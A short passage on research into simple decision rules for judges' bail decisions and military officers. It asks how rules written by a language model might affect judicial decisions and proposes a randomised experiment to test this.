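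*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which military officers trained in simple decision rules decided as accurately as officers trained in more complex methods. It also reports that simple decision trees with a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. If so, a written rule could give judges better cues, and the same cues for everyone, without necessarily making their reasoning simpler. The paper also says judges should be free to consider important facts that the data don't include.

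These rules came from statistics or from human researchers, and there seems to be no comparable study of people using rules written by a language model. The closest evidence is the apartment-pricing research, in which seeing a model's formula sometimes made people less likely to correct its worst mistake. The judges' rule is also based on thousands of past cases, whereas a language model can write an equally convincing rule without data from the court that will use it. A good experiment would give a model-written rule to randomly chosen judges, compare their decisions with those of other judges, and record whether judges who depart from the rule are right to do so.
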